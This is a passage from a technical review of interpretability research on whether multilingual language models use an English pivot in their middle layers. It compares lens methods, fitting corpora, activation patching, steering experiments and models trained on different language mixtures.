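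The results from the logit lens and the mixture could also both be correct. Gurnee and colleagues found that in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the roughly 25 most active word directions of the Jacobian lens explain at most 10% of the variation in hidden states. The mixture uses enough dimensions to cover 98% of the variation. If the open models are similar, most of a state could resemble other states for Turkish text, while the small part that a lens decodes corresponds to an English word.

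### Changing only the fitting corpus

To test the effect of the fitting corpus directly, He and colleagues fitted one Jacobian lens on 100 English web texts and another on 100 Chinese ones, then applied both to the same hidden states. The states came from the last position of each of 80 prompts, at four layers each of Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B.

One prompt, in Chinese, gives Beijing as the capital of China and asks for the capital of the United Kingdom. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English-fitted lens ranks "London" first, while the Chinese-fitted lens ranks the Chinese name, 伦敦, first. Both lenses read the same hidden state, so the difference comes entirely from the lens.

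The next table shows how often two lenses had different top tokens at layers 21, 24, 26 and 29 in Qwen and layers 22, 26, 28 and 31 in Ministral. The ridge lens, which is related to the tuned lens, uses a linear map fitted by regression.

| Model and pair of lenses | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Fourth layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
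| Ministral, English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| Ministral, two English fits | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Ministral, two Chinese fits | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| Qwen, English and Chinese, 100 texts | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen, English and Chinese, 300 texts | 79% | 61% | 54% | 64% |
| Qwen, English and German, 100 texts | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |
| Qwen, English and Chinese ridge lenses | 91% | 94% | 78% | 24% |
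| Qwen, English Jacobian and English ridge | 92% | 62% | 49% | 49% |

The most important control compares two lenses fitted on separate sets of texts in the same language, which shows how much the top token changes because of the sample alone. In Ministral, the top token changed for 1–10% of prompts in this comparison, and for 64–100% when the language of the texts changed. Qwen has only one lens per language, so it lacks this control.

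Script can't be the only cause, because the English and German lenses also give different results, even after the researchers excluded words that look alike in the two languages. Both lenses in the last row were fitted on English, so the difference between their results shows that the type of lens can matter about as much as the corpus.

Two lenses can give different top tokens in the same language. In Ministral, the researchers compared token identities, so " London" and "London" would count as different. They also identified the most common script among each prompt's top tokens across the layers. For 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, this was Latin with the English-fitted lens and Chinese with the Chinese-fitted one. The script did not differ in this way for prompts whose expected answer was a digit or a proper noun with the same token in both languages.

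With 300 texts, the split between scripts became less frequent, although the top tokens differed about as often as before. The effect on the apparent language may therefore be smaller for a lens fitted on more text. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 texts. He and colleagues estimate that fitting a lens on that many texts for Qwen3.5-9B would take about 110 hours on one graphics processor, so it would be feasible to repeat the test at that size.

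### Why the corpus affects the top token

The Jacobian lens averages a hidden state's effects over the corpus used to fit the lens, which may explain why the apparent language depends on the lens. In Chinese text, the later layers turn many ideas into Chinese words, so an average over Chinese text probably includes some of that conversion, while an average over English text includes conversion into English words.

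For a corpus that mixes the two languages, with a share p of English and texts of equal length, the average is

J_mixed = p J_English + (1 − p) J_Chinese.

The difference between the scores of "London" and 伦敦 before normalisation follows the same formula, and normalisation doesn't change which is higher. Suppose the English-fitted lens puts "London" ahead by 6 and the Chinese-fitted lens puts 伦敦 ahead by 2. With p = 0.5, "London" leads by 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2. With p = 0.2, 伦敦 leads by 0.4. The two tie at p = 0.25, so a lens fitted on any corpus that is more than a quarter English ranks "London" first.

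These numbers are invented, but the formula means that a lens fitted on a mostly English corpus will usually give a mostly English reading, and no single mix of languages is obviously neutral. A useful check would be to apply a lens fitted on Chinese text to English prompts. If it showed Chinese words, few people would conclude that the model processes English by translating it into Chinese.

### The same readout feature behind two words

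Even when the two lenses give different top tokens, the tokens often have the same meaning. He and colleagues split the score of each lens's top token into contributions from the readout features described earlier, then compared the largest contributors. At layer 26 of Qwen, the same feature contributed most under both lenses for 75% of prompts, although the top tokens differed for 51%. In the London example, one feature contributed most to both "London" and 伦敦.

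The 75% includes the prompts on which both lenses chose the same token, where a match is much easier. It still implies that at least 21 of the 41 prompts with different top tokens share the feature. Across all four layers, the match rate for different top tokens was 44% in Qwen and 60–61% in Ministral. At Qwen's first tested layer, only 26% of all prompts had the same leading feature.

A shared feature could have been something general, such as a feature for capitalised names, so the researchers compared all the contributions together. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.70 between the English-fitted and Chinese-fitted lenses, and below 0.10 between different concepts from the same kind of task. Much of what the two lenses share is therefore specific to the concept. But two fits in the same language had a similarity of 0.98–0.99, so the corpus affects more than the final choice between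 two translations.

### A Chinese antonym in Claude

These results bear on the conclusion in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the model "in some sense 'thinks in English'" and separately represents the language in which it should answer. When asked in Chinese for the antonym of 小 (small), the model answered 大 (big). In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens showed the English tokens "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer, as well as the word "Chinese".

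The example comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that the paper uses unless it states otherwise. The authors report that their main results held up when they varied the size of the fitting corpus, which resembled training data, and when they restricted the kind of text. Their description of these tests doesn't mention a lens fitted on Chinese. The size of the corpus effect in Claude is unknown because He et al. didn't test it.

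The paper's comparison of lenses shows how much the reading depends on the method. The logit lens also showed "opposite", then "big" or "large", and then the Chinese answer. The tuned lens mostly showed the final answer, with "big" at lower ranks. Someone who used only the tuned lens might have concluded that Claude thinks in Chinese.

Gurnee and colleagues have stronger evidence than the readout, because they also changed the hidden state. At each layer, the lens has a direction for every token, given by the rows of W_U J_ℓ. They measured how much of the state lies along the directions for two words, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the state alone:

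h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c), with c = V⁺h.

The columns of V are the two directions, its pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the amounts c, and σ swaps those amounts. When the researchers swapped "big" with "long" and "bigger" with "longer", the answer changed from 大 to 长, the Chinese word for "long".

The exchange produced the right new answer, which should not have happened if "big" had appeared only because of the fitting corpus. These directions therefore affect how the model chooses its answer, but they may not be specifically English. "Big" and 大 may have similar directions, just as "London" and 伦敦 share a readout feature, so exchanging the English pair could also change the Chinese pair.

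Repeating the exchange with the directions for 大 and 长 would test this. If it worked equally well in the same layers, there would be no reason to call the intermediate step English. A second test could replace the "big" direction with the one for 大 in those layers. An unchanged answer would suggest that the two directions represent the same concept in the model. Both tests should use a lens fitted on English text and another fitted on Chinese text, because the directions contain J_ℓ and therefore depend on the corpus.

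A separate test is needed to tell whether the model uses the language named in the readout, such as "Chinese", for its task. In another experiment, the same researchers gave the model eight short passages and swapped the direction for each passage's language with the direction for another language, such as Spanish with French. The model then said that a Spanish passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about as often in every task, whether or not the swap changed the result.

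A language name can therefore appear in the list without controlling the language the model writes in. Swapping the "Chinese" direction for the "French" one in the antonym prompt would test this. If the answer became "grand", French for "big", the model would be using that direction to choose its output language.

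## Interventions and models trained on other languages

Exchanging "big" for "long" inside Claude tested whether later layers use a particular part of the hidden state, which a token list can't show. A list gives the rows of W_U closest to a hidden state, but later layers may ignore the part of the state that matches those rows. If a researcher changes part of the state and the output changes as predicted, the later layers must be using that part. The vocabulary also matters less, because the researcher reads the model's normal output instead of projecting a middle layer.

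The idea of an English pivot covers at least three claims, all consistent with finding "flower" at the top of a middle layer's list. The sharing claim is that the model uses the same internal representation of a concept for several languages. The bias claim, which Wendler and colleagues favour, is that this shared representation is also closer to English words than to words of other languages. The translation claim, the strongest of the three, is that the model forms the English word itself and then translates it.

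Interventions can help distinguish between the sharing, bias and translation claims. If the sharing claim is right, a concept taken from a German prompt should still work when inserted into a French one. If the bias claim is right, English words should steer the model better than words in the language of the text. If the translation claim is right, removing the English word from the middle layers should make the answer disappear. The answer should remain when the same word in another language is removed instead.

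### Copying a hidden state between prompts

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested the sharing claim with activation patching, copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another. They gave Llama-2-7B pairs of translation prompts, such as one for translating the German word for book into Italian ("libro") and one for translating the French word for lemon into Chinese (柠檬). They took the hidden state that one layer produced at the last position of the first prompt, put it at the same layer and position in the second run, and let that run finish. The next table shows the model's output across 200 prompt pairs with various concepts.

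| Layer of the copied state | Output | Concept from | Language from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | second prompt | second prompt |
| 12–16 | limone | second prompt | first prompt |
| from about 16 | libro | first prompt | first prompt |

The middle row is the most informative, because neither prompt's correct answer is the Italian word for "lemon". The copied state must already specify Italian but not yet contain "book". The later layers then get "lemon" from the French word earlier in the second prompt. The output language therefore reaches the last position before the concept does. This order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual recall that found the opposite order.

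Separate arrival doesn't show that the concept is independent of language, because the model could still represent the French and German words for a thing differently and learn a separate conversion for each pair of languages. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states at the word to be translated across several prompts about the same concept in different languages, then inserted the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. The model translated the concept better with this average than with the ordinary states. If each language had its own representation, the average should have been a useless mixture. They report similar findings for six other models, including Aya-23-8B and Qwen 1.5 7B.

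This is good evidence for the sharing claim, but it leaves the bias claim open. Suppose the state for a concept in language ℓ is c + a_ℓ, where c is the same in all languages and a_ℓ is specific to one. Then

average of (c + a_ℓ) = c + average of a_ℓ.

Averaging partly cancels out the language-specific parts, which could explain why the average works so well. But it leaves c unchanged, so if c lies close to the English word, the average does too.

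### Steering with English words

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to steer Llama-3's Spanish and Chinese text with a vector built from English words. They took the model's hidden state for "Good" at a middle layer, subtracted the one for "Bad", and added the resulting vector while the model continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. Reversing the vector should make the continuations more negative. For comparison, they also built vectors from "Bueno" and "Malo" for Spanish and from 好 and 坏 for Chinese. The next table gives the average sentiment scores, with higher scores being more positive.

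| Text and intended change | No steering | Words in the text's language | English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, more negative | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.139 |
| Spanish, more positive | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.159 |
| Chinese, more negative | 0.178 | 0.152 | 0.161 |
| Chinese, more positive | 0.178 | 0.153 | 0.179 |

The results of Wu and colleagues give little support for their claim that steering across languages is consistently successful. English words changed the score by at most 0.017, while the standard deviation across random seeds is 0.022 to 0.040. With ten independent seeds per condition, none of the four changes from English words is larger than about one and a half times its standard error. The attempt to make Chinese text more positive failed with words from both languages, and the Chinese words moved the score in the wrong direction.

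On Spanish text, Spanish words produced a larger change than English ones in both directions. If English had a special role in the middle layers, the English words should have worked better. The result doesn't support the claim of English bias, but it is too noisy to rule it out.

Wu and colleagues got much clearer results outside natural language. In one experiment, they used 846 additions such as "4=1+3". From English phrases like "Eight equals to five plus", they derived a vector that changes the model's next word from "three" to "two", and added it at the plus sign. At best, the model wrote the smaller number in more than 90% of cases and then added another number to keep the sum correct, as in "4=1+2+1". In another experiment, they added the W_U row for "start" minus the row for "end" at the opening bracket of a Python call like range(end). At best, this changed 67% of 159 calls to the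 form with two arguments, range(0, end).

So information taken from English text or tokens can control output in digits and code. But a number vector derived from English phrases may represent the number itself rather than anything specific to English. Deriving the same vector from Chinese phrases would test this. If it worked as well, the result would support shared representations of numbers and would not be evidence for or against a preference for English.

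### When the output language is settled

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, compared patching with the logit lens on whole sentences. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, for example well from Hindi to English and badly from Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the hidden state at the end of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time and only for the first generated token.

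A copied state can help because it contains the meaning of the sentence or only because it specifies the output language. To separate these effects, the researchers also copied states averaged over many sentences and states from a different sentence with the right language but the wrong meaning. They scored the output with chrF++, which measures character and word overlap with a reference translation.

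In Gemma-3-4B, English was the target of the good direction in six of the comparisons. When the researchers moved the copy from layer 15 to layer 16, the gain measured against the English reference rose from 8.0 to 28.5 points. When they used a state from the wrong sentence, it rose from 7.8 to 28.5. The state at layer 16 therefore switches the output to English without adding any information about the particular sentence.

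The meaning of the sentence begins to matter one layer later. In comparisons where both directions have the same target language, the advantage of the right sentence over a wrong one grew from 0.43 points at layer 16 to 4.43 at layer 17. Similarly, on the multiple-choice reading test Belebele, copying the state for the right question gave 22% correct answers at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying the state for another question never gave much more than the 25% expected from guessing.

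The order was the same in two other models.

| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Meaning | Choice between related languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama the switch builds gradually over layers 10 to 13, so the first two stages are harder to tell apart. The last column comes from two pairs of closely related languages, Nynorsk (one of two written forms of Norwegian) with Swedish, and Ukrainian with Russian. Patching supports that column only weakly in Gemma, because the copied state changed the language of at most 12% and 8% of outputs, compared with 68 to 94% for English.

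### Is English the default?

Qian and Scherrer conclude that the middle layers first contain a default English signal. The patching results don't show this directly, because every copied state that turned the output into English came from a prompt that asked for English. Such a state would be expected to specify English, so the result is little evidence about the middle layers when the prompt asks for Nynorsk or Chinese.

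The difference in timing is more relevant evidence. States that specify English take effect around layer 16, and those for most other languages around layers 22 to 24. But the early group also includes other widely used languages in Latin script, which in these comparisons can only mean German. Dumas and colleagues likewise found that the state specifying Italian took effect at layers 12 to 16. Early layers could therefore favour a group of common languages rather than English alone. The two experiments don't contradict each other outright, because they use different models and one translates single words while the other translates sentences.

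Qian and Scherrer applied the logit lens to Gemma on translation from English to Nynorsk, a task that doesn't ask for English output. They added up the probabilities of words, such as articles and prepositions, that exist only in English. The total rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22 and fell to 0.03 by layer 33. These words are a tiny part of the vocabulary, so chance can't explain the peak.

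The total for all Latin-script tokens is less informative. It stayed near 0.50 up to layer 15 and reached 0.94 at layer 19. The early value may mostly reflect the share of Latin-script tokens in the vocabulary, and the later rise would be the same for English and Nynorsk because both use Latin script.

The English words at layer 22 fit both the bias claim and the translation claim, but this example has a serious weakness because the source sentence is itself in English. The lens may be showing the beginning of that sentence, which the model needs for the translation. The case for a pivot would be much stronger if English function words also peaked when the model translated from Chinese to Nynorsk.

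The lens and the patching also give different timings. A copied state can switch the output to English at layer 16, where the lens gives English function words a probability of only about 1%. The lens may miss information that later layers use. However, the two measurements come from different states, since one prompt asks for English and the other for Nynorsk. Applying the lens to the copied states at layer 16 would show whether it detects English later than patching does.

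Changing interpretable features also failed to switch the output to English. The researchers selected three to seven sparse autoencoder features per layer that they had checked by hand for a link to the languages involved. Adding or removing these features left the share of English outputs at its normal 0 to 5%, while copying or shifting the whole state raised it to 76–97%. For Nynorsk and Swedish, a small set of features described the difference between the languages well at layers 24 and 25, but changing them hardly affected the output. So the last position may not control the output language, even when the language is easy to identify there.

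None of these experiments includes the removal test needed to support the translation claim. They show that models share concepts between languages and that a single position can determine the output language, but both findings would also hold for a model that never formed an English word.

### Models trained on less English

Comparing models is another way to test the pivot. If the English phase comes from English training text, it should weaken or give way to another language in models trained on other mixtures of languages. *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-2 with eight models for Japanese, Chinese, French and Arabic. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared Aya-23, a model for 23 languages, with Llama 3.1 and Chinese-LLaMA-2. Wu and colleagues also looked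 at Baichuan-2 and BLOOM. The next table shows how these models differ from the Llama models.

| Model | Training text | Tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Swallow | Llama-2, then 90% Japanese and 10% English | Llama-2's, with 11,176 tokens added |
| LLM-jp-3 | 48.6% Japanese, 45.8% English | its own |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | Llama-2, then Chinese | Llama-2's, with 20,000 tokens added |
| Aya-23 | balanced mix of languages | its own |
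| Baichuan-2 | mainly Chinese and English, shares undisclosed | its own |
| BLOOM | fairly balanced mix of languages | its own |

The tokenizer and the training text both changed in every row, so these comparisons can't separate their effects. The earlier comparison of Llama-2 with two Japanese models has the same limitation.

Zhong and colleagues used the logit lens on 166 sets of words with the same meaning in several languages. In the Japanese cloze task, English dominated the middle layers of Llama-2, while Swallow showed a mixture of English and Japanese. LLM-jp-3 showed mostly Japanese from its early layers on, although almost half of its training text was English.

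LLM-jp-3 also used Japanese when translating between other languages. When it translates the French word "préparation" into Chinese, its middle layers show the Japanese word 準備, while Llama-2's show the English fragment "prepar" and Swallow's show both. These results contradict any claim that multilingual models must pass through English in particular. But Llama-2 probably has no single token for 準備, so its list couldn't have shown the word even if the hidden state had represented it.

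The researchers added to the problem by multiplying the lens probabilities of a word's tokens, which favours single-token words. Suppose a Japanese word is one token in LLM-jp-3 and three tokens in Llama-2, and the lens gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.6. The word's probability is then 0.6 in LLM-jp-3 but 0.6³, or about 0.22, in Llama-2. An English word with a probability of 0.3 would rank below the Japanese word in LLM-jp-3 and above it in Llama-2, even though the lens gave every Japanese token the same probability.

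One of the eight models, Claire-Mistral, may come closer to changing only the training text. It is Mistral 7B with further training on French, and its middle layers gave French a low probability in translation. If it kept Mistral's tokenizer, this would suggest that further training alone doesn't easily replace English. But the researchers didn't compare it with the original Mistral, and they warn that their French and English words overlap.

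The researchers also asked 49 questions about "our country" without naming it. When asked in Japanese for the country's official language, Llama-2 answered "English", while both Japanese models answered "Japanese". An English pivot could have this effect if it introduced American facts as well as English words. Llama-2 was also trained on very little Japanese text, so it may simply have learned a weaker association between questions in Japanese and Japan.

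### Several languages, or none, in the middle layers

The results for Aya-23 are less clear-cut than those for LLM-jp-3. Trinley and colleagues added up the lens probabilities of translations in 13 languages over 54 translation tasks. When Aya translated from English to Chinese, Japanese tokens also appeared at layers 20 to 27, which they interpret as the model drawing on related languages. English still had significantly higher probabilities than the other languages, so the result supports the view that a balanced model has a weaker English bias, but not that it has none.

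Their lens formula multiplies the hidden state by W_U without mentioning the final normalisation. If they left it out, the probabilities depend on the length of the hidden state, which can differ between layers and models. That would matter because they counted only probabilities above 0.1.

The results for Chinese-LLaMA-2 also differ between studies. Trinley and colleagues found that Chinese dominated most layers of the 7B version, even with English input. Zhong and colleagues, who tested the 13B version, report that most of the further-trained models still relied mainly on English. Chinese-LLaMA-2 could be an exception, but the studies also used different tasks and added up tokens in different ways.

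Wu and colleagues looked at ordinary Wikipedia sentences and so needed a language label for every token, including those that several languages share. They estimated p(z | w), the probability that token w belongs to language z, from how often the token occurs in text of each language. The share of language z in a hidden state h is then proportional to

Σ p(z | w) × p_lens(w | h), added up over all tokens w.

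This approach divides a token like "an" among the languages that use it, but it still needs a baseline for the mix of languages in the vocabulary.

Baichuan-2's middle layers leaned towards Chinese even when the input was English. The researchers call it a Chinese-dominant model, but Zhong and colleagues classify it as balanced. Its developers haven't disclosed how much of its training data was in each language, so one can't tell whether the model leans towards the language it was trained on most.

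BLOOM showed no clear language in its middle layers, where the closest tokens were mostly symbols. Yet, as in the other models, the hidden states of English sentences and their Chinese translations were more alike than those of unrelated sentences. That comparison covered 5,260 sentence pairs and didn't project the hidden states onto the vocabulary. It suggests that a model can share representations between languages even when the logit lens can't decode them into any language, which supports the claim of sharing but not the claim of English bias.

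### Changing the training text with a fixed tokenizer

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) come closest to isolating the effect of the training text. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. They always trained the tokenizer on equal amounts of all five languages, so it didn't change with the mixture. The larger models have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters.

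To see what the layers do, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model. It replaces the feed-forward parts with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and each feature can contribute to several later layers. For each feature, they counted how often it was active in each language and calculated the entropy

H = −Σ p_ℓ log p_ℓ,

where p_ℓ is the share of its activity that falls in language ℓ. They scaled the result so that 0 means a single language and 1 means all five equally.

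In every 12-layer model, this score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the output. A model trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, followed the same curve, with a peak at layers 5 and 6. The four-layer models didn't show the pattern, so it seems to appear only above a certain depth.

A model that never saw English text can't have learned to translate through English, so sharing between languages doesn't require an English pivot. Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space a "pivot language", but a pivot in this sense doesn't have to be a human language.

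The score, however, is a poor test of the bias claim. A feature with 60% of its activity in English and 10% in each of the other languages still scores 0.76, so a layer can look highly multilingual while leaning strongly towards English. The overlap between each language's own features and the English ones is a more useful measure. It rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English in the training text increased. The tokenizer stayed the same, so the change in the text must explain the rise, unless the rise is within the normal variation between training runs.

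That makes the training text a likely cause of at least some English bias, but it doesn't rule out the tokenizer as another cause. Even with equal amounts of text for each language, the tokenizer often split Arabic words into small pieces, which the first layers, up to layer 3, then had to put back together. Harrasse and colleagues consider this part of the reason for the models' weaker performance in Arabic.

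In the same models, the processing of determiners (words like "the") stayed largely language-specific. The researchers say this agrees with a 2025 study by Schut and colleagues, which they also cite for a general bias towards English-like representations. If determiners usually bypass the shared space, an English pivot does not easily explain the English function words in translation to Nynorsk, which are more plausibly a trace of the English source sentence.

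Harrasse and colleagues have released their models, so others could repeat the Llama-2 experiment on them. If English leads for fewer layers as its share of the training text falls from 90% to 20%, then the language mix affects the lens result even when the tokenizer is fixed. This would complement the test proposed earlier for the models of Meister and colleagues, which were trained on the same text with different tokenizers.
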